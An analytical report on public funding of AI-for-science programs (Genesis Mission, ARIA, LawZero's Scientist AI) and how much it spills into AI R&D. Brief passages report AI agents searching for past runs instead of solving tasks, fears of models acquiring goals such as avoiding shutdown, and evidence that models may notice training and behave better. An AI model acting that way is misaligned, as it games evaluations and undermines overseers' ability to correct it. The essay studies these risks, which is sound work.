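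so a lead of 200 points means that A should win about 76% of the time. A win against a stronger opponent raises a rating more than a win against a weaker one.

The ratings measure Gemini's assessment of an idea, not whether the idea is true. FutureHouse's Robin ranks its proposals in a similar way and has the same limitation. Unlike AlphaEvolve, Co-Scientist can work on questions that no program can score, but it has a weaker check on its mistakes.

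Nothing in this procedure is specific to biology or physics, so an AI researcher could ask Co-Scientist for ways to make training more stable and test the best suggestions within hours. But Google built the system with its own money and can already use it this way. Giving the national laboratories access adds users and feedback. If thousands of physicists and chemists report which proposals were useful, Google may learn how to make its models better at judging ideas, which would also help in AI R&D. How much it can learn depends partly on what it may keep under its agreements.

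### Who may train on federal data

Gil told Congress in 2025 that the right datasets would take AI beyond language and code to "physics and chemistry and engineering". Several AI companies would presumably like to train on such datasets. The laboratories hold decades of measurements, simulations and operating records that nobody else has, including more than 30 years of data from plants that process radioactive waste.

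Section 50404 specifies who must prepare the data and requires that scientists get the resulting models. It doesn't say whether a company that helps with the preparation may use the data to train a commercial model, or whether it would owe the government anything in return. It leaves both questions to the department and individual contracts.

Much of the data is already open. ModCon's catalog connects to eight others that together hold petabytes of data, and it is adding descriptions that make the contents easier for people and AI to understand. For open data, Genesis mainly saves companies the trouble of cleaning it. A condition in a partnership agreement would have little effect, because a company that disliked it could download the data without signing anything.

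For other data, ModCon has prepared several standard agreements, including one for AI projects in open science, one for projects that are not open, and an addendum for proprietary or sensitive data. A "Data Use Plan" is supposed to keep each project's results in line with the mission and reduce the risk of unauthorized use. In April 2026 ModCon was still discussing how to track and protect the data. Its slides list the agreements but do not show whether a partner may train a general model on the data it receives, keep that model after the project ends, or use it for AI R&D. At a House hearing in December 2025, Democrats questioned Gil about data privacy, MeriTalk reports.

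Most of this data, such as protein structures, would probably teach a model little that helps AI R&D. The department's scientific software may be an exception, since large, well-tested programs are good material for learning to code. ModCon's public leaderboard could be another, since it will score models on scientific programming and other research tasks, and developers could train on similar tasks.

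The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends that users reach scientific data through an API, an interface that answers requests from other software. The think tank proposes this to help build scientific models, but an API would also let the department see who requests what, set different limits for different users, and cut off a partner that broke the rules. A partner could still save the answers and train on them later, so the limits would have to be low enough to prevent anyone from copying the whole dataset. Once a company has trained a model on a full copy, the department has no practical way to take the data back.

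## Programs meant to serve safety: British grants and Scientist AI

Safety is a small part of the Genesis Mission, but other funders have devoted whole programs to it. Britain runs several such programs and also funds AI that does science, partly through the same agency. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is designing an AI that could help scientists without pursuing goals of its own. Both cases test whether a funder can direct its money to safety, or at least keep it away from AI R&D.

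### ARIA's AI Scientist call

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government launched in 2023, funds risky research. In October 2025 it invited proposals from teams with a working "AI Scientist", meaning a general research agent that can also test its ideas in a laboratory. ARIA's technology chief, Rowstron, explains in *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (2025) that such systems had attracted a lot of hype and that he wanted to find out what they could really do.

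ARIA had planned to spend up to £3 million on five or six projects. It received 245 applications, more than for any of its earlier calls, and doubled the budget to £6 million for 12 projects, according to ARIA's *AI in Science*. That is an average of £500,000 per project for nine months of work.

ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) asked for two-page proposals. Applicants had to give evidence, such as publications or short case studies, that their system could already form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and write a report. They had to choose one problem they were confident the system could solve and a harder one on which it might fail. They also had to state what people would do, since ARIA wanted the AI to produce most of the hypotheses.

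ARIA judged proposals on the system's capability and degree of automation, the research problem, what the agency could learn, and cost, so a system that needed less human help had an advantage. Safety was not a condition of funding. Only one of ARIA's published answers to applicants' questions dealt with ethics. It concerned anonymized medical images, and ARIA merely reserved the right to ask for further approvals or safeguards.

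A technical rule may have done more to limit spillovers. When one applicant asked whether the AI could do all its experiments on computers, including training models on medical images, ARIA replied that the AI had to work with a laboratory. This kept out purely computational projects like those of AutoScientists, which are very close to AI R&D. But the rule applies only to the funded project. ARIA gets a license to use the results, not the system, so a team is free to use its agent for machine learning elsewhere.

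Some of the money went to companies with much larger backers. Edison Scientific and University College London are studying why the parts of cells that break down waste fail with age, and Lila Sciences has a grant for an "AI NanoScientist". A team at Oxford is working on cancer vaccines. Cultivarium's project aims to find better ways of delivering DNA, though Cultivarium calls it a "self-improving" AI scientist.

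The final reports were due by about October 2026. ARIA's November 21 list of results includes none of them, so it is too early to say whether the systems solved even their easier problems.

ARIA has published results from Albert, an AI scientist it built in-house. One of Albert's agents makes initial observations. A second then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses among them, and a fourth runs the chosen experiment. The second, third and fourth agents repeat this cycle until the third decides that the theory is complete. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes tests in five simulated worlds, each with about five laws invented so that the models could not rely on memorized science.

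Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world when running on GPT-5.5 and two when running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five laws with either model. ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not penalize wrong laws, so these scores somewhat overstate Albert's ability. The scores had risen sharply within six months as companies released better models. In a separate test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and letting it write programs or remember earlier strategies made surprisingly little difference. ARIA seems to have gained far more from commercial AI than its own additions could contribute to it.

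The experiment also produced a small safety lesson. In early runs, agents sometimes looked for records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the laws, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another.

### What Britain spends on each side

The AI Scientist call is small compared with the government's AI for Science Strategy of November 2025. The strategy includes £137 million for data, computing and people, and drug discovery is an early priority.

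The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. (The institute was formerly called the AI Safety Institute and may be the one that FutureHouse thanks for its support.) The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, and the first round of grants supported about 60 projects in eight countries. Its backers include ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amazon contributes computing.

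The Alignment Project supports work in fields such as game theory, the theory of computation, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Its research agenda includes the question of how people could check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. One proposal is to have two AIs argue opposite sides, on the theory that it is easier to spot a flaw in an argument once an opponent has pointed it out.

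A fund like this is easier to direct toward safety than a science program is, because it can reject any proposal that is not about alignment. But alignment research can still speed up AI development. For example, training on human preferences, which came partly from alignment researchers, helped turn raw language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

ARIA also runs a safety program, Safeguarded AI, with an initial budget of £59 million. It and the Alignment Project total £86 million, compared with £143 million for the strategy and the AI Scientist call. These figures cover different periods, and the safety total excludes spending on the AI Security Institute's own staff. Even so, Britain's spending on safety is substantial compared with its spending on AI for science, which is unusual.

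### Safeguarded AI and its change of plan

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI can work in critical systems, such as power grids, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

1. People and AI agents write a mathematical model of the system, including what they are uncertain about.
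2. They write a specification of what is acceptable. For a grid, it might be P(blackout | AI in control) ≤ P(blackout | AI does nothing) + ε, where ε is the extra risk they will tolerate.
3. AI searches for a certificate, a piece of mathematics that proves the system meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

A certificate can be very hard to find but is much easier to check. Suppose x is how far the grid's frequency is from normal, and the controller halves x every second. The function V(x) = x² is never negative and falls to a quarter of its value each second, which proves that the error shrinks toward zero from any starting point. For a real grid, a neural network might have to find V, but nobody needs to trust the network because the checker can test the V it finds. People still have to trust the model of the grid and the specification. If the model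 leaves out a kind of storm that cuts two power lines at once, the proof does not cover that storm.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this work. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the award required strong governance and security standards, which the AI Scientist call did not. ARIA canceled the award in November 2025 before choosing a winner.

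In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains that leading models had improved faster than expected and that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would probably appear soon without its help. Dalrymple therefore judged that the grant would have little additionality. Few funders reach that conclusion publicly, especially so close to awarding the money.

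The £18 million went instead to the mathematical tools, which ARIA will release for anyone to use. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on tasks built with these tools. A model that has to write a program for sorting lists might pass 20 tests by memorizing the answers. If it also has to prove that the program works for every possible list, cheating is much harder. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs will also make ARIA's tools more useful.

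This is the second of the five routes from science to AI R&D, in which a grant supplies automatically checkable tasks. ARIA intends the result, so it is not a capabilities spillover. For someone who wants to slow general AI, though, this is awkward work for a safety program, because practice at proofs probably also improves a model's mathematics and programming. The harm is probably small, because AI companies already have many such tasks. The benefit depends on whether developers use proofs in the systems that matter most.

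In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's updated plan from May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Under Ammann, the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its most likely early demonstration was a firewall, with a proof of correctness, for the connections that power and water systems use. A US military program showed about a decade ago that software with such proofs could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter, but the proofs took a great deal of expert labor. If AI greatly reduces that labor, the program will have produced what Sandbrink and colleagues call a defensive technology.

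### How Scientist AI works

ARIA's AI scientists choose their own experiments, but Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to avoid building AI that pursues goals. He launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop an alternative. Developers usually train a language model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio fears that this training can give a model goals nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown.

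In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe Scientist AI, which would explain observations and give probabilities. They want it to predict what people and other AIs will do, including when they lie, without having a stake in the outcome.

The design starts with training data that separates claims from facts. If a company's press release says that its drug lowers blood pressure, the system records only that the company made this claim on a certain date. Facts are limited to things such as direct measurements, proofs and program outputs. The aim is for the model to explain why people write what they do instead of learning to imitate them.

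The central part, the Predictor, estimates P(y | x, D), the probability that statement y is true given the question's context x and the training data D. It is meant to approximate what Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working before any evidence arrives. The company would issue its press release with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.6 if it didn't. After the press release, the probability that it works is

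(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

so the claim counts for little. If an independent trial then gives a positive result that is eight times as likely when the drug works, the probability rises to 75%.

For harder questions, an Explainer suggests statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor gives each a probability and averages over them. For example, to predict whether a second trial will succeed, it could assign a probability of 0.75 to the drug working and 0.25 to the first result being luck. If the second trial has a 0.9 chance of success in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the overall probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The scientist can read the explanations as well as the final probability.

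Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the model for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers can add later events to the data for a new model, but they cannot choose between versions based on which led to better outcomes. This should make training less likely to teach the model how to change the world.

Anything that requires action, such as searching the web, happens in separate code that people can inspect. That code includes a guardrail, which asks the Predictor how much an answer would raise the chance of a harmful event H that the developers have defined. It withholds the answer if

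logit P(H | answer) − logit P(H | no answer) ≥ α

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is the limit. With α = 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2%, a difference of 0.70, but allows one that raises it from 1% to 1.2%, a difference of 0.18.

### The safety argument and its limits

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

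P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous models among randomly initialized ones with a similar training score, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof's result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can compute either directly, but they argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

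Errors in real models are unlikely to be independent. A single blind spot about how people come to rely on a chatbot could cause thousands of misjudgments. The theorem does not require independence, but without it there is no good reason to expect a number anywhere near that small. The argument also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

The model might also not report everything it has learned. Bengio and colleagues reply that it must reason through explanations in ordinary language, but they concede that it might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

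### Who pays for it and what exists

LawZero started with nearly $30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its donors. The Gates Foundation added a grant two months later (LawZero, 2025), and Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Bengio and colleagues also thank ARIA and two Canadian research funders, NSERC and CIFAR. Eric Schmidt's philanthropies have supported FutureHouse and The AI Scientist as well as this alternative to them.

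The donors are funding more than one use of Scientist AI. LawZero first set out to build a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Scientist AI would read what an agent proposes to do, estimate the chance of harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. LawZero also expects the system to suggest hypotheses in medicine, climate research, cybersecurity and AI safety, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

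By late 2026 LawZero had published mostly theory. The July 2026 paper states what the system that converts the training data must do, but gives no algorithm for it. It also proposes experiments to test its assumptions, such as deliberately searching for dangerous models among those with similar training scores.

LawZero's *Research* describes one finished experiment, on ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in particular, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families usually identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained and behave better than usual. The experiment is useful alignment research and shows why a system without hidden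 goals would be valuable, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI would be such a system.

### The earlier idea of STEM AI

The hope of getting scientific help from an AI without dangerous motives predates LawZero. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described one version, STEM AI, in a 2020 overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a powerful model only on science, engineering and mathematics problems, keep it isolated, and use interpretability tools to check that its reasoning stayed within those problems. A model with no information about people would have trouble deceiving or manipulating them.

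AlphaFold fits most of this description, but it can do only one kind of task. General research agents don't fit it because they run on language models trained on a large part of the internet, including a great deal of text about human psychology and AI. Removing that knowledge would now mean giving up the models that made the agents useful. Hubinger also expected STEM AI to be less competitive at any job that involves understanding people.

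Bengio's design lets the model learn about people but is meant to remove the motive to use that knowledge against them. It is more practical than STEM AI because it can learn from ordinary text. However, its safety is harder to argue for, because an error in training could give goals to a system that already has the knowledge needed to pursue them.

### Objections to a scientist without goals

Many critics point out that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, query the Predictor for the probability that each one achieves a goal G, carry out the action a with the highest P(G | a), and repeat. Bengio and colleagues agree that their result does not rule this out. They answer that the goal would then be in code that people can read, behind a guardrail, rather than hidden in the model. That is an advantage when a responsible organization runs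 the system, but someone with a copy of the model could write their own loop without the guardrail.

Science also requires action, because somebody has to choose the experiments. The Predictor can help without having goals. A program could use its predictions to calculate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty between two equally likely explanations. An experiment that gives the same result either way is worth 0 bits of information, one that always identifies the right explanation is worth 1 bit, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth about 0.53 bits. A scientist could then choose from the highest-scoring experiments. This seems a good approach as long as a person approves each experiment. In an autonomous laboratory that makes thousands of choices over several months, the whole system would behave much like an agent, even if the Predictor inside it had no goals. LawZero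 is working on agentic versions, but its safety case does not cover them.

A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. If a trusted AI announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while an announcement of 5% might have kept it open. Either forecast could prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues would have the surrounding code choose between them by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with less risk of harm. This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be.

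The most important objection about capabilities spillover is that a system that understands science will also understand AI R&D. An engineer could ask whether a change to a training program will lower the model's error, or which of 20 designs is most promising. Scientist AI would not need goals to answer, and well-calibrated answers would save expensive experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), LawZero's earlier proposal, lists helping researchers build even smarter AI more safely as one of three main intended uses.

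The reply is that AI companies will build more powerful systems anyway, and that it would be safer to do so with an honest predictor than with agents that might sabotage the work. That is a good reason for an AI company to switch from agents to Scientist AI. It is a weaker reason for a funder to pay for Scientist AI if companies would use it alongside their agents, because AI R&D would then speed up and the danger from the agents would remain. Developers could in principle define H to include speeding up an unsafe AI project, but a single question about training rarely reveals what the asker is building, so the guardrail would either miss most cases or block a lot of harmless research.

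Bengio's design could therefore make AI for science safer without making it less useful for AI R&D. It is also not yet clear that the system would be as good at science as current agents. LawZero says there is no trade-off between safety and accuracy, but its argument for accuracy assumes very large amounts of data and computing.

### Can research agents help alignment as much as AI R&D?

Even a funder that supports only alignment research may want to pay for agents to do it. Whether that helps depends on how much the same agents speed up AI R&D. One published forecast predicts which of ten research areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, AI will first make ten times faster. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easy it is to check results and how much the work depends on people's time rather than chips, then averaged the ratings with those from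 three AI models. A higher overall score means an area is easier to speed up.

| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
| Control of untrusted AI | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Oversight of more capable AI | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
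| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pretraining methods | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The forecaster concluded that most capabilities research will speed up first, but pretraining methods score below three of the safety areas because testing them takes so much computing.

Each score is a weighted average, Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ, where rₖ is the rating on factor k and wₖ is its weight. The two most heavily weighted factors, at 2.5 each, nearly cancel out. Capabilities research averages 7.5 on ease of checking results, compared with 3.4 for safety research, but safety research leads by 8.1 to 4.5 on freedom from computing limits. Most of the final gap therefore comes from factors with smaller weights, including how much routine engineering the work involves, whether companies have a financial incentive to automate it, and whether a misaligned AI would sabotage it.

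The result is fairly stable. Leaving out sabotage reduces the gap from 1.24 to 0.94, and closing it would require raising the weight on computing from 2.5 to about 5.4. That weight could be reasonable if chips turn out to be the main limit on AI R&D. The ratings are also judgments made in about a week, so the forecast is best read as a careful guess.

One critic of the forecast expects task length to favor safety more than the ratings suggest. Once AI can do projects that last weeks, a developer may need weeks to test whether a new version does them better, while much alignment research could still proceed through tasks that take minutes or hours.

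The experiments of 2026 provide only a little evidence. Google used AlphaEvolve, which had already shortened Gemini's training, to help design probes that look for signs of misuse in Gemini's internal activity. Safety research can evidently benefit from such a tool when a program can score the result, but many alignment questions have no such score. An agent can quickly improve a detector's accuracy on known examples, whereas it is much harder to tell whether a theory about the goals of future AI is right.

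Expert judgment can partly replace an automatic score. In another 2026 experiment, researchers gave an agent the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its work like a conference submission. This method would also suit alignment research, and it is a better test than having an agent reproduce published results that may be in its training data. But it takes up the time of experts, who are in short supply, and is too slow for training a model on thousands of attempts.

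The forecaster recommends building tools that automate safety research now, but warns that some will also speed up capabilities research. The overlap is large because an agent that runs interpretability experiments needs most of the same software as one that tunes a language model. A funder could reduce this overlap by paying for things that only alignment research needs. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and test whether an agent finds it. This scores alignment work separately, and practice at finding hidden flaws seems less useful for building a more capable model than a general tool for running experiments.

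## How much public money adds and whether funders can direct it

Enforcing a condition on a grant takes money and effort, so a condition is worth having only if the grant could noticeably speed up AI R&D. Public programs spend very little compared with AI companies, which suggests that most of their grants could not have that effect. But economists have found that much of the benefit of a research grant falls outside its intended field, and a few datasets or people may matter far more than their cost suggests.

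### Public, private and safety spending

The White House's headline figure for the Genesis Mission was over $5 billion across several years. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in 2026 alone, Amazon plans $220 billion in capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, or up to about $740 billion in total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending for the third quarter at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the four companies spend $5 billion in a little over two days.

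Spending on AI safety is closer in size to Genesis. The figures for 11 philanthropic funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). These figures are often best guesses, some money may be counted twice, and the total includes policy work and training as well as alignment research. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, puts funding for technical safety research at only about $100 million a year, but that estimate is older and narrower.

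The bulletin also leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for safety overtook philanthropic funding in about 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Philanthropic funding has grown so fast since then that it may be ahead again.

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that donors' spending could soon reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year, though AI safety would get only part of it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money depends on AI companies' stock listings. The OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give $250 million for safety in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Safety funding may therefore rise and fall with AI companies' fortunes.

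### A worked estimate

A rough estimate of how much a program adds to AI R&D is

spillover = P × a × r

where P is the program's spending, a is the share that pays for additional research, and r is the share of that research that helps AI R&D. Suppose half of Genesis's $5 billion pays for research that would not have happened otherwise, and a fifth of that research helps AI R&D. The result is $5 billion × 0.5 × 0.2 = $0.5 billion, or 0.07% of the companies' $740 billion.

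This compares several years of public money with one year of private money. If Genesis spends the $5 billion evenly over three years, the result falls to $167 million a year, or 0.02%. But the $740 billion is too large for a fair comparison, because many of the new data centers will serve customers instead of researchers. If a quarter of it supports AI R&D, the private figure is $185 billion and the share rises to 0.09%. The table applies both corrections and varies the other two inputs.

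| Case | Additional share | Share that helps AI R&D | Spillover per year | Compared with $185 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5% | $17 million | 0.01% |
| Middle | 50% | 20% | $167 million | 0.09% |
| High | 80% | 50% | $667 million | 0.36% |

Two of the 41 early Genesis projects could directly help AI R&D, which matches the 5% in the low case. Another 11 could help indirectly, through chips or electricity. Including them raises the share to 32%, so the 50% in the high case looks hard to justify, although these percentages are shares of projects rather than money.

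Because private spending is growing so quickly, a small addition brings progress forward very little. If spending rises 84% a year, the time it takes to grow by a share s is

t = ln(1 + s) / ln(1.84)

which is about half a day in the middle case and two days in the high case.

Private spending could also fall. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the five largest spenders, including SpaceX, had alarmed investors, and that all but Microsoft spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. If AI companies halved their budgets, the percentages in the table would double but stay below 1%. Public money would probably add more then, since fewer companies would do the same work anyway.

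An extra $167 million a year would raise the philanthropic funding expected for AI safety in 2026 by about 9%, roughly a hundred times the proportional increase that the same sum makes to AI R&D. A public funder worried about AI can therefore probably do more good by funding safety than by trying to keep its science grants from helping AI companies.

### Where dollars may mislead

The estimate assumes that a public dollar contributes as much to AI R&D as a private one. That is reasonable if both buy chips, but it could be badly wrong if a grant pays for something companies lack, such as rare data, automatically checkable tasks or an unusually good researcher.

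Under the same assumptions, private spending grows by about 5% in a month. To bring AI progress forward by a month, the $167 million in the middle case would have to contribute as much to AI progress as about $9.6 billion of private spending, or almost 60 times as much per dollar.

Public money has probably worked well within a single science. The Protein Data Bank and the CASP contest cost little to run compared with what they contributed to AlphaFold, but they mostly advanced biology. For a dataset to have a similar effect on AI R&D, models would have to learn a general skill from it that companies could not teach them with existing data. This would be difficult because companies already have vast numbers of programming and mathematics tasks.

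Researchers are a stronger example. A fellowship may cost $100,000 a year, and a handful of researchers can matter a great deal to a frontier company, as the moves from AlphaFold to Anthropic and from Ai2 to Microsoft suggest. But both companies also hire from universities and from each other, so the grant adds only the difference between the person they hired and the next-best candidate.

Some past spillovers into AI have been very large. Fist and colleagues point out that today's AI chips descend from video game processors, and that the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, grew out of Google's efforts to improve its search results. Neither came from a science grant, but they show that an average can hide a rare, large effect. If a program had a 1% chance of producing an advance that brought AI forward by six months, the expected effect would be almost two days, more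 than three times the middle estimate.

Nobody can measure a chance like that in advance, and the same argument applies to games, advertising and most other uses of computers. The argument is stronger for a project that develops general agents or new training methods than for one that measures proteins. The dollar estimate is therefore a fair guide to a broad program such as Genesis, but a poor one for its most unusual projects.

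### What economists have measured

The best evidence on where research money ends up comes from medicine. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studies how grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) affected patenting by drug and biotechnology companies. Simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded fields would be misleading, because NIH may give more to fields that are already promising.

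Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using NIH's funding rules. Expert panels score applications, and each institute funds them in order until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. If a research area has ten applications near the line, about five should succeed. If seven succeed, the area has received a windfall that has little to do with its prospects. The researchers then checked whether areas with windfalls went on to produce more private patents.

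An extra $10 million in grants led to about 2.7 more patents, though the uncertainty ranges from roughly zero to more than five. A second method, which tracked changes in funding over time without using the windfalls, gave a more precise estimate of 3.2. Total patenting would not have risen if the grants had only replaced research that companies would have done anyway, so additionality seems to have been fairly high, at least in medicine.

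Much of the benefit went to diseases the money was not meant for. In the windfall comparison, $10 million produced 1.4 patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for other diseases. An analysis that did not use windfalls gave 2.7 and 2.3, so "about half" is a safer summary than "most". This makes sense because a cancer institute may fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps aging researchers.

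The result also depends on how one divides the credit. A typical patent in the data cites 14 publications. $10 million produces about 2.5 patents that cite the funded research if each research area behind a patent gets an equal fraction of the credit, and 18 if every area was essential and gets full credit. AlphaFold raises the same problem, since the public archive, the contest and Google's money may each have been indispensable.

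Knowledge probably also spreads beyond its intended field in AI for science, but the estimates from Azoulay and colleagues don't carry over. All the patents they counted were in the life sciences, so the study cannot show how much a health grant helps a computer company. The balance of public and private money is also very different. NIH paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, and companies paid for 59%. Genesis, at $1.67 billion a year, amounts to about 0.2% of the four technology companies' capital spending, so a company is much more likely to have reached the same result on its own.

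Myers and Lanahan's study of Energy Department grants, which found three further patents for every one by a grant recipient, also provides evidence that funders have difficulty directing innovation toward particular technologies. To identify the technologies the department was trying to advance, they matched the wording of its grant topics with classes of patents, according to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*. In the abstract of an earlier version, Lanahan and Myers report that producing patents in a chosen technology costs much more than producing patents of any kind.

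This is a bigger problem for a funder that wants to advance a particular technology than for one that only wants to avoid advancing AI R&D. If spillovers were spread evenly across all technologies, very few would reach AI R&D. A grant for a general research agent is different, because the agent itself is useful for AI R&D from the start. To check which technologies a program affects, a funder would need to evaluate what gets invented as well as who invents it, as *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) recommends.

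Scientists are also expensive to redirect. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how biomedical researchers responded when NIH offered money for specific topics. A topic's similarity to their earlier work mattered much more than the amount offered. Being in the top 1% for similarity affected a scientist's decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The abstract of a draft of the paper estimates that getting a scientist to make a fairly small change of direction takes four times the usual funding, or about $1 million more a year (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018).

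The published version adds that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists and so repay the extra cost. The practical lesson for AI funders is to look for people who already work close to the desired topic. Britain's Alignment Project does this by funding game theorists and specialists in the theory of computation. Paying cell biologists to become alignment researchers would probably cost much more per useful result.

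The exact price of redirecting scientists may not generalize, because the NIH figures describe established biologists before language models. Students are presumably cheaper to redirect, and AI may make it easier for anyone to enter a new field. If it does, it will be easier to steer alignment research with public money, but also easier for scientists to move into AI R&D.

### Large, negligible or steerable

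Sam Rodriques and Shengran Hu come closest to claiming that AI for science will greatly speed up general AI. Rodriques called an AI scientist a step toward general intelligence, and Hu suggested that systems like The AI Scientist could improve themselves. Both have a stake in the idea, and neither claims that public grants in particular would make the difference. The best argument for their view is that science contains many hard problems with real answers, so an AI that learns to solve them might become better at every kind of research. Periodic Labs and Lila are testing this, mostly with private money.

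Some evidence supports the opposite view, that public money adds almost nothing. David Dalrymple said ARIA canceled its £18 million award because AI companies would soon do much of the work anyway. FutureHouse's experience also supports this view, since other groups could build similar agents. The argument is strongest for agents and weakest for data, which companies have much less reason to pay for.

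Some critics doubt that AI for science does much even for science. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while progress held steady or slowed by most available measures. They suspect that researchers have too many papers to read and too little reason to take risks. AI tools that produce still more papers would be like extra lanes on a highway that leads to a crowded toll booth. They also worry about errors in the use of machine learning, which have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. None of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI led to a clinically useful tool.

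A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay describes the language models of mid-2025, while the optimists mean much more capable systems. The objection is fair, and models have improved a great deal since then. But it is a weaker answer to the point about incentives, because a better model will also produce more papers if universities reward papers.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss spillovers into AI R&D, but their argument bears on whether a grant's scientific benefits justify them. If a grant for research agents produces less scientific progress than its funder expects but helps AI engineers just as much, it is a worse use of money than it seemed. Following their advice would not entirely avoid spillovers. They want funders to support research on how science works, as well as tools that find errors in scientific code. An agent that can check code and reproduce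 the results of papers would be very useful in AI R&D, where a program can often score the agent's attempts.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank IFP, argue that governments can steer AI. They reason that the order of discoveries matters and depends partly on where data is available. AI advances fastest in fields where it can read most of the knowledge and check its answers, so releasing the right dataset can bring about a particular benefit sooner. They recommend projects that companies are unlikely to pay for, such as building a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) for designing antibiotics, or releasing the US drug regulator's records on failed medicines.

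The essay's precedents are encouraging, but they were easier cases than AI. The Human Genome Project made genetic data public, which helped prevent companies from patenting it broadly. Operation Warp Speed helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, less than a tenth of the normal time. Both projects had one clear goal, whereas the essay acknowledges that general-purpose AI has many uses. It also concedes that almost any proposal looks small beside private investment in AI. Its examples of video games and search engines are a further warning, because nobody steering those projects could have foreseen how they would contribute to AI.

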